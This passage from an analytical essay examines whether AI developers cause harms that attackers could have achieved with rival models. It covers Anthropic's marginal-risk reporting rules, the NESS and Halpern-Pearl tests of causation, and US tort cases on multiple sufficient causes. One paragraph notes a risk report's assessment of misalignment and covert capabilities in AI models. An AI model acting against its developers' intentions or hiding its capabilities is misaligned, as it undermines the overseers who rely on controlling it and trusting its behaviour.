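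In return, the company promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is limited. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own model adds little, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how that comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a risk report. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with power to appoint directors, must also approve it.

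These rules would make it harder for Anthropic to hide a large total risk behind a small marginal figure. But they don't change the payoffs in the game, and they leave much to the company's judgment. Anthropic does not define a "major role", and the officer who helps make the original decision also interprets the policy. Anthropic also describes marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. This is a problem because A, B and C can each treat the risk from the other two as unavoidable, even though the three together could avoid all of it.

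### The influence of a careful developer

Developers have a reasonable case for not acting alone. In the lower two rows of the table, A spends $100 million a year on safeguards that protect nobody. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate a break-in. To the extent that attackers can switch to another model, A could do more good by spending the money on safety research. Williams and colleagues quote a similar argument from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

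Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain a promise to pause that the company would not have honored. The old escape clause also gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

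There is some evidence that a careful developer can influence others. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and that these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new reporting. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments or competitors to act. A calculation of marginal risk that holds competitors' behavior fixed leaves out that benefit.

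Developers can also abuse the argument, because any of them can claim to be more careful than the others. If A, B and C all make that claim, at least two of them are wrong.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how the influence argument works in practice. It bases its assessment of misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight is about competitors' models, which is appropriate because a rival's failure to control its own systems does not make Anthropic's any safer.

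According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In a detailed review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the ratings for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons are also low. If the risks are low in absolute terms, Anthropic has less need to argue that it adds little to them. Mowshowitz welcomes the report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk, but finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats covered. The evidence about substitute models is most extensive for cyberattacks.

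Anthropic acknowledges that it speeds up its competitors. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, other developers train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own work and pick up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's success encourages investment. Anthropic weighs this against benefits such as its delayed release of Mythos Preview, its support for some safety legislation, and the information it publishes about risks. It concludes that the benefits of its continued development outweigh the downsides. Mowshowitz sees some merit in these claims, but observes that the company can't be objective about them.

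If Anthropic is right about its effects on competitors, the marginal risk calculation should include those effects too. A company that stays at the frontier to influence its rivals can't treat their models and safeguards as fixed when it estimates how much risk its own model adds.

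## Does a supplier cause a harm that would have happened anyway?

After an attack, a developer may argue that its model did not cause the damage because the attacker could have used another one. The but-for test, under which an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, supports this argument. But under the same test, neither Alice nor Cynthia killed Ben, because he would have died if only one of them had acted.

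Describing the harm in more detail doesn't repair the test. The extortion group discussed earlier carried out three simultaneous break-ins, one each with models A, B and C, and any one of them was enough to shut the company down. If the harm is "a shutdown by three break-ins", each model was necessary for it. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this kind of description assumes the answer. Adding details could make anything a cause, even the hat an injured person was wearing, and the law is usually concerned with the death or the ruined house, whatever its exact time or manner.

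The other repair is to apply the test to all three models as a group. Without A, B and C there would have been no shutdown, so the group was a but-for cause, and perhaps each member was a cause too. But removing A, B, C and an unrelated poetry chatbot would also have prevented the shutdown. Grouping therefore doesn't exclude the chatbot, or distinguish a model the attackers used from one they ignored.

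### A necessary part of a sufficient set

A spark, oxygen, dry fuel and suitable weather are together enough to start a fire, but the spark alone is not. In their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré used this idea to define a causally relevant factor as one that belongs to a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the result, but would not be enough without it.

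In a similar account from 1965, the philosopher John Mackie described a cause as an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or INUS condition. The spark is insufficient because it needs oxygen. It is non-redundant because the oxygen and fuel would not have caught fire without it. The whole set is sufficient but unnecessary, because a fire could have started in some other way. According to Wright and Puppe, however, Mackie used this account only for general causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events. When two causes were each enough, he counted the pair as a cause but neither member. On that view, the three models together caused the shutdown, but no single model did.

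Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, applied the idea to particular events and called the result the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In its later and more careful form, the test is:

*Something was a cause of a result if and only if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all actually present and together enough for the result, and the set would not have been enough without it.*

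The word "actually" matters, because a condition that would have been present only in other circumstances can't help to complete the set.

Suppose a north fire and a south fire merge and burn down a house, and either alone would have been enough. The north fire, oxygen, dry fuel along its path, the right wind and a house to burn form a set of conditions sufficient to destroy the house. This set doesn't include the south fire, and it would no longer be sufficient if the north fire were removed, so the north fire is a cause. The south fire is a cause for the same reason.

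The same reasoning applies to the shutdown. One set of conditions contains the exploit that A wrote, the group's decision to run it, the flaw it attacked and the company's lack of a backup system. Together these were enough to shut the company down, but the others would not have been enough without A's exploit. A is therefore a cause, and B and C are likewise causes.

The test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. If any two of the three break-ins were enough to cause the harm, A's and B's form a sufficient set without C's, and A's is necessary to that set. Exposure at any two of the five asbestos mines was enough to harm the worker, so each mine forms such a set with any one of the others. Wright (2021) reports in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the NESS test, as do a growing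 number of the courts that know of it.

### Models that nobody used

In pre-emption, the attacker plans the whole operation with A while B and C remain unused substitutes. In Wright and Puppe's equivalent case, one fire burns down a house before a second fire arrives. The second fire would otherwise have destroyed the house, but any set of conditions that includes this fire is sufficient only if the house is still standing when it arrives. The house had already burned down, so the second fire was not a cause.

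A set of conditions for an attack with B would likewise have to include the attacker asking B for help and acting on its answer, and the attacker did neither. A is therefore a cause of the attack, and B and C are not. Because B and C were available, the attack would have happened without A, as A's developer says, but the developer is wrong to conclude that A was not a cause.

This holds even if the substitute would have been worse. In a much-discussed example, one enemy poisons a desert traveler's water and another, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the canteen. The traveler dies of thirst. Emptying the canteen caused the death, even though the poison might have killed the traveler sooner. By the same reasoning, A's developer can't deny causation by showing that B would have made the attack faster or more destructive.

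### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Computer scientists have developed a more formal approach that keeps the but-for question but allows the circumstances to change. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, sets out a definition that he developed with Judea Pearl. It begins with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations showing how they affect one another. For the shutdown, let A, B and C each equal 1 if that model's break-in happens and 0 if it doesn't. The shutdown variable S also takes the value 1 or 0:

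S = max(A, B, C)

Leaving out some technical detail, A = 1 is a cause of the shutdown if it meets three conditions:

1. The break-in with A and the shutdown both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which (a) changing A to 0 would prevent the shutdown, and (b) keeping A at 1 would still produce it. Condition (b) must also hold if any of the altered variables, or any variables on the path from A to the shutdown, return to their actual values.
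3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

The test for A sets B and C to 0. The shutdown then happens if and only if A is 1. With A at 1, it still happens if either B or C returns to 1. A is therefore a cause, and by symmetry so are B and C.

Condition 2(b) matters most in cases of pre-emption. In Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the causal model includes only who threw, both throws count as causes. For only Suzy's throw to count, the model must also include whose rock hit the bottle.

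Suppose an attacker prefers AI model A, would use B if A were unavailable, and would use C if neither were available. The causal model needs one variable for whether each AI model is available and another for whether the attacker uses it. To test whether B is a cause, we suppose that A and C were unavailable, so that the attack depends on B. We then restore the fact that the attacker did not use B. The attack no longer happens even with B available, so B fails condition 2(b). A passes because the attacker did use it.

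Halpern concludes that to show in court that one person's shot killed the victim and another's did not, a lawyer needs a fact that would have been different if the other shot had been fatal, such as the side on which the bullet entered. Usage logs could provide this kind of evidence for AI models.

### Degrees of responsibility

Both definitions give a yes or no answer. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of degree. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on a particular cause. Then:

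degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has zero responsibility. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1.

The table applies the formula to the three models. Model A is a cause under both definitions in every row, though it is a but-for cause only in the third.

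| What the attackers did | k for A | A's responsibility | Sum for the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used all three, and any one was enough | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Used all three, and any two were enough | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| Used all three, and all were necessary | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Used only A, with B and C available | 0 or 2 | 1 or 1/3 | 1 or 1/3 |

The other rows show that the thirds in the top row are not shares of the damage. Dividing a harm into shares that add up to the whole requires a different method, such as the Shapley value. Halpern himself calls the formula naive and suggests that 1/2^k may sometimes fit people's intuitions better, which would give each model in the top row 1/4.

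The bottom row has two answers because Halpern lets the modeler exclude far-fetched circumstances. If the modeler holds fixed that the attacker didn't use B or C, removing A is enough to prevent the attack, and A's responsibility is 1. But it may be far-fetched that a determined attacker who couldn't use A would ignore two equally good models. If so, the attack depends on A only when B and C are also unavailable, and A's responsibility falls to 1/3. B and C then reduce A's responsibility without having any of their own, and the other two thirds is not assigned to anyone.

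Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone believed. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if investigators recover an exploit that is equally likely to have come from A, B or C, each model has a degree of blame of 1/3. The top row of the table also gives 1/3, but here only one model contributed to the attack.

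Blame may depend on what someone ought to have believed. Halpern gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing about its well-documented side effects. Given the doctor's actual beliefs, the degree of blame is zero, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. A developer that never tested its model for dangerous capabilities would be in a similar position.

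### Missing safeguards

Even if A caused the attack, its developer may have done nothing wrong by offering the model. The complaint may be only that the developer left out a safeguard. *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases* (Fischer, 1992) reports that courts almost universally require a causal link between the culpable part of the defendant's conduct and the injury. This requirement is called tortious-aspect causation.

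Fischer's main example is a steam locomotive that a railroad runs without a spark arrester, a device that stops sparks from escaping. Someone who sues over a brush fire must show that a spark from the locomotive started the fire and that an arrester would have stopped that spark. The second point is easy to prove if arresters stop 99.9% of sparks and much harder if they stop 70%. If the complaint is that the manufacturer failed to tell the railroad to fit an arrester, the claimant must also show that the railroad would have read the warning and acted on it. He observes that courts can often only guess how people would have reacted.

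A claim about a missing filter on model A raises similar questions. Did the attacker get the exploit from A, and did the exploit contribute to the attack? Even if so, under the but-for test the missing filter is not a cause if it would not have blocked the request or if the attacker would have succeeded with B instead.

The NESS test treats these two possibilities differently. If the filter would have let the request through, its absence was not necessary to any sufficient set, so the omission was not a cause. If the filter would have blocked the request, its absence was necessary to the set that includes the request, A's answer and the attack, so the omission was a cause for the same reason that A is. The attacker's willingness to use B makes no difference, because B is outside that set.

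The difference can be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, attackers using A cause ten expected harms a year, and 90% of them could switch to an equally good model. Suppose the missing filter would have blocked 95% of their requests, with the same success rate for attackers who could switch and those who couldn't. The filter's absence is then a NESS cause of 9.5 harms a year. But 8.55 of those would have happened anyway with B, so the filter's absence is a but-for cause of only 0.95.

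The Halpern-Pearl definition can also treat omissions as causes, but it then risks counting too many of them. If one of a hospital's 100 doctors forgets to treat a patient, the other 99 have also failed to treat that patient. Halpern deals with this by ranking situations by how normal they are. Doctors normally treat only their assigned patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause. Legal standards can also define what is normal. A seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of death if it was below the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the forces were extreme.

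On Halpern's account, if most developers filter dangerous requests, a missing filter is abnormal and can count as a cause. If a race to the bottom leads them all to drop their filters, having none becomes statistically normal, and the omission might no longer count. The account can avoid this result because Halpern also lists moral judgments and agreed conventions as sources of normality. But he acknowledges that a modeler could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable normality ranking.

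Sometimes two precautions fail together. Fischer describes a manufacturer that leaves an essential instruction off a label and a user who never reads the label, and a bystander is hurt. Correcting either omission alone would not have prevented the injury. The same could happen if A's developer sent no alerts about suspicious use and the cloud company hosting the model never checked for alerts. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, both omissions are causes, each with a responsibility of 1/2. Wright and Puppe would count only the omission that first made the precaution's failure irrevocable. That would be the developer's omission if the time for sending an alert had passed before the cloud company was due to check.

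Another disagreement is over whether an attacker's malice keeps the supplier from being a cause of the harm. If Anne carelessly spills gasoline and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette maliciously, the law has traditionally held that she is not. Halpern can reproduce this result by treating malicious acts as abnormal. Wright and Puppe would say that Anne caused the fire either way, and would treat Bob's malice as a possible limit on her legal responsibility. Deliberate misuse of AI always involves a malicious actor like Bob, so Halpern's approach could imply that A's developer did not cause an attack, even if no other model existed.

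### What counts as sufficient

Critics have objected that the NESS test depends on an unclear idea of sufficiency. In Halpern's example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone would not be, so Claire appears to be a cause under the test.

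Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern answers that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient. Once Pamela has drunk the poison, she ends up dead either way, because it kills her if she is still alive when it takes effect, and otherwise she is already dead. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop, since it might have to include her lack of natural immunity and the absence of an antidote.

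Wright and Puppe respond by distinguishing lawful sufficiency from causal sufficiency, terms that also appear in the subtitle of Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001). Drinking the poison is lawfully sufficient for Pamela's death because it guarantees that she will die. It is not causally sufficient, because that would require every step of death by poisoning to have occurred, and David interrupted the process.

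This gives the right answer only to someone who already knows the steps. Halpern complains that Wright never defines a causal law or says when one is relevant, and argues that a proper definition of sufficiency needs structural equations. But *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that Halpern's attempt to formalize the NESS test fails, because in one example it does not count a shot as a cause even though the victim would have lived without it.

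For AI, the disagreement probably matters little in practice when the records are good. If logs show that the attacker took the exploit from A and never opened B, both approaches count A as a cause and B as an unused substitute. The disagreement matters more when the attacker consulted both models and it is unclear which model's answer the attacker used.

### Very small contributions

An attacker might take a complete plan from A and a minor suggestion from B. Halpern discusses a similar problem using Wright's example of two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, when 14 are enough to cause the injury. The 15 units were sufficient alone, but whether the 13 also count as a cause depends on the causal model. If the larger polluter could have released only 15 units or none, the smaller discharge is not a cause. If the larger polluter could have released, say, four units, the smaller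 discharge is a cause, because with only those four units the injury would depend on the other 13.

Halpern regards this dependence on the causal model as an advantage, because it makes people argue openly about which model best represents the facts. Wright would count the smaller discharge in either case, because the larger polluter did release "at least" one unit, and that unit together with the other 13 makes a sufficient set. Puppe disagrees with her co-author here and would not count a contribution that was too small to cause the harm alone when another was large enough to do so.

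Wright's approach counts even trivial contributions as causes, but he would generally deny liability for them on separate grounds. Chockler and Halpern's formula can give them too much responsibility. If one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them, and another has a single vote for the same candidate, the single vote gets a responsibility of 1/2. Halpern suggests looking at what fraction of the possible changes would make the smaller contribution decisive. Only an even split would do so, so the figure falls to 1/1,000. A minor suggestion from B would get a similarly low score if A's contribution could have varied in as many ways.

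### Harm that leaves nobody worse off

A developer could accept that its model caused the shutdown and still deny that the model harmed the company. On a comparative view of harm, harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the attacker would have used B to the same effect, A's availability left the company no worse off, so on this view it did not harm the company.

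The comparative view moves the but-for test from the definition of a cause to the definition of harm, so the firing squad is a problem again. Ben would still have died if only one of Alice and Cynthia had held her fire, so on this view neither harmed him. A defender can reply that they harmed him together, because he would have lived if neither had fired. That reply works for three models that all took part in an attack, but less well in pre-emption, where the only group whose removal would have helped the company includes models that the attacker never used. The alternative view is that death, or a hospital without working computers, is a harm in itself, and that whoever causes it does harm even if something else would have caused it later.

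Wright and Puppe still consider what would have happened otherwise, but treat it as a limit on legal responsibility. They hold that a defendant who caused an injury may escape liability if some other, "non-responsible" condition would almost certainly have caused it anyway. If an arsonist burns down a house, a flood that would soon have destroyed it might qualify, but a second arsonist would not. A's developer would have trouble meeting this standard. A 90% chance that the attacker would have switched to B is probably not certain enough, and if B's developer was also careless, B is hardly a non-responsible condition.

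## What do courts do when several causes were each enough?

Under the NESS test, all three models are causes of the shutdown. But to recover its losses, the company would have to persuade a court, and American courts still start from the but-for test, although they have made exceptions to it for more than a century. Many of the early cases involved steam locomotives, whose sparks started fires that sometimes merged with other fires before reaching anyone's property.

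### Merging fires

The best-known case is *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1920. Jacob Anderson sued a railroad over a fire that started in a bog near his land in August 1918. His evidence was that a locomotive set the fire, which smoldered until October 12, then flared up and burned his property. Shortly afterwards, one of the large fires that swept northeastern Minnesota that day reached the same place. The railroad blamed other fires, which the wind had been driving towards the land. A jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83.

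On Anderson's account this was pre-emption, because the bog fire arrived first. But the court also considered whether the fires had merged. It ruled that a railroad could not escape liability by showing that its fire had merged with another for which nobody was responsible, as long as its own fire was "a material element" in the destruction.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in 1898, in *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. P. & S. S. M. Ry. Co.* A fire started by the railroad's negligence met a second fire that had "no responsible origin", and either alone would have destroyed the property at the same time. The court held that the railroad was not liable.

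Twenty-nine years later the same court declined to extend that rule. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co.* (Owen, 1927), sparks from a locomotive had started a fire northeast of the plaintiff's property, while a fire of unknown origin approached from the northwest. The two merged 940 feet from the property and destroyed it, as either would have done alone. The court made the railroad pay for the entire loss. Owen reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defense, both would escape liability and the innocent victim would bear the loss.

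He was still willing to excuse a railroad whose fire had merged with one started by lightning, or with a forest fire large enough to engulf the railroad's. But the railroad had to prove that the other fire was of this kind, and it had not tried. The northwest fire was small and only a day old, and nothing suggested a natural cause. The origin of the second fire therefore mattered in Wisconsin, unlike in Minnesota, but uncertainty about it counted against the defendant.

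### The "substantial factor" test and section 27

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Its second Restatement of tort law turned the rule for merging fires into a general test. If two forces were at work and each was enough to cause the harm, a jury could find that the defendant's negligence was a "substantial factor" in bringing it about.

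Robertson's *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* describes a 1995 Florida case that shows how useful this exception can be. A policeman named Sanders died of two bullet wounds inflicted a split second apart. One bullet hit his chest, where his bulletproof vest should have stopped it, and the other hit his abdomen, which the vest did not cover. Either wound would have killed him, so the trial judge ruled that the faulty vest had made no difference. The appeals court rejected that reasoning but let the manufacturer win on other grounds.

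The phrase caused trouble, however, because its meaning was unclear. Millette (2013), in *Ford Motor Company v. Walter E. Boomer, Administrator*, explained why the Virginia Supreme Court would not use it. James Lokey, a state trooper, had spent years watching mechanics blow asbestos dust out of car brakes. He had also worked in a naval shipyard in the 1940s. He died of mesothelioma, and the trial judge asked the jury whether negligence by Ford or the brake manufacturer had been a "substantial contributing factor". Millette wrote that some jurors might think this lowered the standard of proof and others that it raised it. The court threw out an award of about $283,000 and sent the case back. Robertson also complains that courts often use the phrase when a second cause makes the plaintiff's case harder, even if the but-for test would work well.

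The Institute dropped the phrase from its third Restatement, whose volume on physical harm came out in 2010. Section 26 keeps the but-for test as the general rule. Section 27 adds an exception for multiple sufficient causes:

*If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time if the others had not occurred, each one is a factual cause.*

Millette read "at the same time" as referring to the harm, not to the acts, so two asbestos exposures years apart can both qualify.

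The Institute's official comments on section 27 give several reasons for the exception. A defendant whose carelessness was enough to cause the harm should not escape liability because another sufficient cause happened to exist. Refusing liability would also leave a victim of two wrongdoers worse off than a victim of one. Without the exception, a landowner who could have collected in full from one careless railroad would get nothing if a second careless railroad had also started a fire large enough to cause the damage.

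### Contributions that are enough only in combination

The wording of section 27 does not cover the worker at the five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two mines was enough to cause the disease, but exposure at one was not, so no mine would have been a but-for cause if the other four had not exposed him. Comment f to section 27 covers such cases using the idea behind the NESS test. A defendant's conduct can count as a cause if it was a necessary part of some sufficient set, even if it was not sufficient alone. Each mine was a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so all five are causes.

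Comment g applies this to toxic substances, but only exposures before the worker contracted the disease count. If the cancer had already developed by the time he left the third mine, exposure in the fourth and fifth did not cause it.

Not all courts have accepted this. In the Ford case, the Virginia court required each defendant's exposure to have been enough by itself to cause the harm, which would excuse all five mines. The court thought comment g fit mesothelioma poorly because the comment assumes a known threshold dose, and doctors had not found one. But it left open whether the comment could apply to other diseases, so a mine might still be held liable if the threshold for the harm were known.

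According to Gold's *Drywall Mud and Muddy Doctrine*, the Supreme Court of Texas was less consistent. Timothy Bostic died of mesothelioma after breathing asbestos from many sources, including drywall compound made by Georgia-Pacific and a glass factory where he worked for two summers. In 2014 the court quoted comments f and g and agreed that his family did not have to prove but-for causation, but then required proof that Georgia-Pacific's product had more than doubled his risk.

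This in effect brings back the but-for test. Suppose 10 people in a group would get a disease anyway, and exposure to a chemical raises the number to 25. The chemical accounts for 15 of the 25 cases, so it is more likely than not to be a but-for cause of any one of them. According to a draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Torts* (2005), courts generally let a jury find that a substance caused a particular person's disease when it more than doubles the risk. In Gold's view, the rule came to impose the same impossible burden on plaintiffs that it was meant to remove.

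Robertson, working from drafts of the Restatement, thinks comment f goes too far in the other direction. In his example, eight people independently lean on a car parked at a mountain overlook, and it rolls over the edge. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Harriet and any three of the others supply exactly 100%, so she is a necessary part of a sufficient set, even though the other seven would have pushed the car over without her.

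Section 36 of the Restatement excuses anyone whose contribution was trivial. Robertson objects that this treats Harriet as a cause and then excuses her for policy reasons, when most people would say that she did no harm. He would go back to the second Restatement and require each cause to be sufficient alone and roughly comparable to the others.

Harriet pays nothing under either approach. The developer of an AI model that gave an attacker one minor suggestion would also pay nothing, if a court thought the suggestion trivial. The disagreement matters much more for the mines, because none was sufficient alone and Robertson's criteria would excuse them all.

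He suggests that older doctrines could deal with such cases. One dates from *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York decision in which 26 mills had polluted a creek, each adding only a nominal amount. The court treated the mill owners as if they had acted together, because each knew that the combined discharges would ruin the creek. A court willing to stretch joint action that far might also treat developers as acting together if they drop their safeguards knowing that their rivals have done so.

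Robertson's other suggestion comes from a case in which a company rented a car with no brakes to a driver who never touched the brake pedal. Neither failure was a but-for cause of the crash. The legal scholar William Prosser proposed that each party should pay for destroying the victim's claim against the other. If the brakes had worked, the driver's failure to use them would have been a but-for cause, and the victim could have sued him.

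This works for two sufficient causes but not for three. If models A, B and C each break into a network and any one is enough, then without A, B and C would each still be sufficient. The victim would have no but-for claim against the developer of either, so A's developer has not deprived the victim of one. The same problem arises with the five mines. Comment f covers these cases directly, which seems a good reason to accept it and leave Harriet's case to section 36.

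Criminal law can be stricter. In *Burrage v. United States*, the heroin case from 2014, the Supreme Court held that the ordinary meaning of the statute's words "results from" was but-for causation, and it was especially reluctant to read a criminal statute more broadly against a defendant. In a civil case under comment f, the heroin might well have counted as one element of a fatal combination. A prosecutor relying on a similarly worded statute against someone who supplied an AI model would face the same difficulty, unless the model's help was sufficient by itself, a situation the Court left open.

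### Paying for the whole loss

When several wrongdoers each count as a cause of a single, indivisible injury, courts traditionally hold them jointly and severally liable. In *Kingston*, the railroad had to pay for all the damage, even though another fire had done as much as its own.

Suppose the worker's losses total $1 million and all five mines are liable. He can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that mine can then seek contributions from the others, perhaps $200,000 each if all five were equally at fault. If three mines have gone bankrupt, the remaining two pay $500,000 each. Under proportionate liability, each solvent mine would pay only its own $200,000, and the worker would be left $600,000 short.

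Owen justified the traditional rule partly by arguing that nobody could tell which fire caused which part of the damage. Robertson notes that many jurisdictions have since modified or abolished the rule and limit some defendants' liability to a percentage based on fault. In the *Bostic* trial, the jury assigned 75% of the liability to Georgia-Pacific and the rest to the glass company, but the appeals courts reduced the award to nothing.

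The choice of rule could matter a great deal for AI. If attackers used one model from a wealthy American company and another from a developer beyond the reach of American courts, joint and several liability would leave the American company to pay both developers' shares of the damages.

### When the other cause is innocent

The argument that a landowner shouldn't be worse off for having two wrongdoers instead of one does not apply if lightning started the second fire. Without the railroad's carelessness, the landowner would still have lost the house and would have had nobody to sue. Making the railroad pay therefore leaves the owner better off than if nobody had done anything wrong.

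*Anderson* nevertheless imposed liability in these cases, and the first two Restatements followed it. By 2007 the lead drafters of the third, Michael Green and William Powers, had doubts. Their draft still treated the careless act as a cause but left the amount of damages for a later project. In an accompanying memorandum, they said they expected the Institute to eventually decide that the defendant should pay nothing.

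Robertson called this unwise. He counted 49 reported cases that had cited *Anderson* by July 2009, and argued that a summary of the law should not overturn a long-established line of decisions. During the coronavirus pandemic, Kohn reported in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that the Institute was still debating whether to bar recovery when the other cause was innocent. Supporters thought it unfair to make defendants pay for harm that would have occurred without any wrongdoing.

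Kohn disagrees with the proposal. She imagines a woman with asthma who has lunch with two infected co-workers, catches COVID-19 and dies. One co-worker knew she was infected and came anyway, while the other had no reason to think she was. The family could recover from the one who knew under *Anderson* if exposure to her alone was enough to cause the death, but the proposal would let her avoid paying by pointing to her innocent colleague. Virginia's court had already rejected that result in the Ford case, where it held that a second sufficient cause was no defense, whether it was innocent or negligent.

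The dispute matters for AI because a second source of dangerous help will often be innocent. An attacker might break into a network in two ways at once, using an exploit written by model A and a technique from a published security paper. The technique might instead come from model B, whose developer had taken every reasonable precaution. *Kingston* does not settle such cases. Owen contrasted fires of human origin with natural ones, but he also described the rule as applying to two causes each due to negligence. A lawfully published paper is of human origin but involves no negligence.

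If the Institute's proposal became law, a careless developer could escape liability because another developer was careful, which is hard to defend. Suppose A's developer was careless, and the exploits from A and B were each enough to shut the network down. The victim could recover everything from either developer if B's developer was also careless, but nothing from anyone if B's developer was careful.

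### Victims who were already doomed

In the cases so far, both causes were operating when the harm occurred, but *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932) involved a danger that had not yet caused harm. A boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed a power company's wire as he fell, and died from the electric shock. The court held that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company would owe nothing for the loss of his life, only damages for any conscious suffering from the shock. If the fall would have left him badly injured, the company would owe the value of his life in that condition.

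The court used the alternative to reduce the damages without denying that the shock killed him. This result is in tension with *Anderson*. In Robertson's version, someone shoots a parachutist whose parachutes have all failed. The shooter may owe nothing if the bullet strikes a few seconds before the parachutist hits the ground, but apparently owes full damages if it strikes at the moment of impact, because the two causes are then simultaneous. Green considers the tension serious enough to justify abandoning *Anderson*. Robertson would accept some inconsistency and would require defendants to prove that the victim's prospects were already poor.

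A's developer might try to rely on *Dillon* after an attack that cost a hospital $10 million. If there was a 90% chance that the attacker would otherwise have used B to do the same damage, the developer could argue that its model cost the hospital only $1 million.

But the comparison is weak, because the boy was already falling, whereas an attacker who has never opened B still has to choose to use it, get a working answer and carry out the attack. Robertson cites an article by Judge Peaslee, who would consider an innocent alternative only if it had made the result certain before the defendant's act took effect. B's developer may not be innocent either. Robertson and his co-authors accept that wrongdoers can benefit from a victim's bad luck, such as old age or illness, but find it too unfair to let them benefit from each other's misconduct.

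### Which AI cases the rules cover

The table applies these rules to the ways several models might be involved in an attack. It assumes that the developers were careless and that their carelessness mattered.

| What happened | Legal causes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all broke in, and any one was enough | All three | Section 27 |
| All three broke in, and any two were enough | All three | Comment f to section 27 |
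| The attacker needed A and B together | A and B | But-for test |
| The attacker used only A, with B and C available | A only | Pre-emption |
| The attacker used one model, but nobody can tell which | Only the one used | Special rules on proof |
| Each model harmed different people | Each model, for its own victims | But-for test |

Section 27 therefore covers only the first two rows, which are probably the least common kinds of misuse. Under the Restatement, as Millette noted, concurrent causes must be "operating and sufficient" at the time of the harm. A model the attacker never opened was not operating, so it is not a concurrent cause, and B's developer does not have to pay for an attack planned entirely with A.

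The same requirement makes it harder to hold A liable, since section 27 doesn't apply when no second cause is in operation. A seems to fail the but-for test as well, because the attack would have happened without it. Courts still hold the actual cause liable in pre-emption cases. One justification is that an attacker who had to start again with B would have struck later, so A was necessary for the harm at the time it happened. What might have happened with B afterwards affects only the damages, as in *Dillon*. This is less convincing if switching models takes five minutes, but few courts would want a developer's liability to depend on how long switching takes.

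### Would safeguards only have diverted the attacker?

Tortious-aspect causation gives A's developer a better defense, because the careless part of its conduct may be only a missing filter.

In Robertson's account, the court identifies the injury and the careless conduct. It then imagines that conduct corrected just enough to be careful, with nothing else changed, and asks whether the injury would probably have been avoided. A speeding driver who hits a pedestrian can argue that he could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed. A's developer can likewise argue that a filter would only have sent the attacker to B, while admitting that A was used and should have had the filter.

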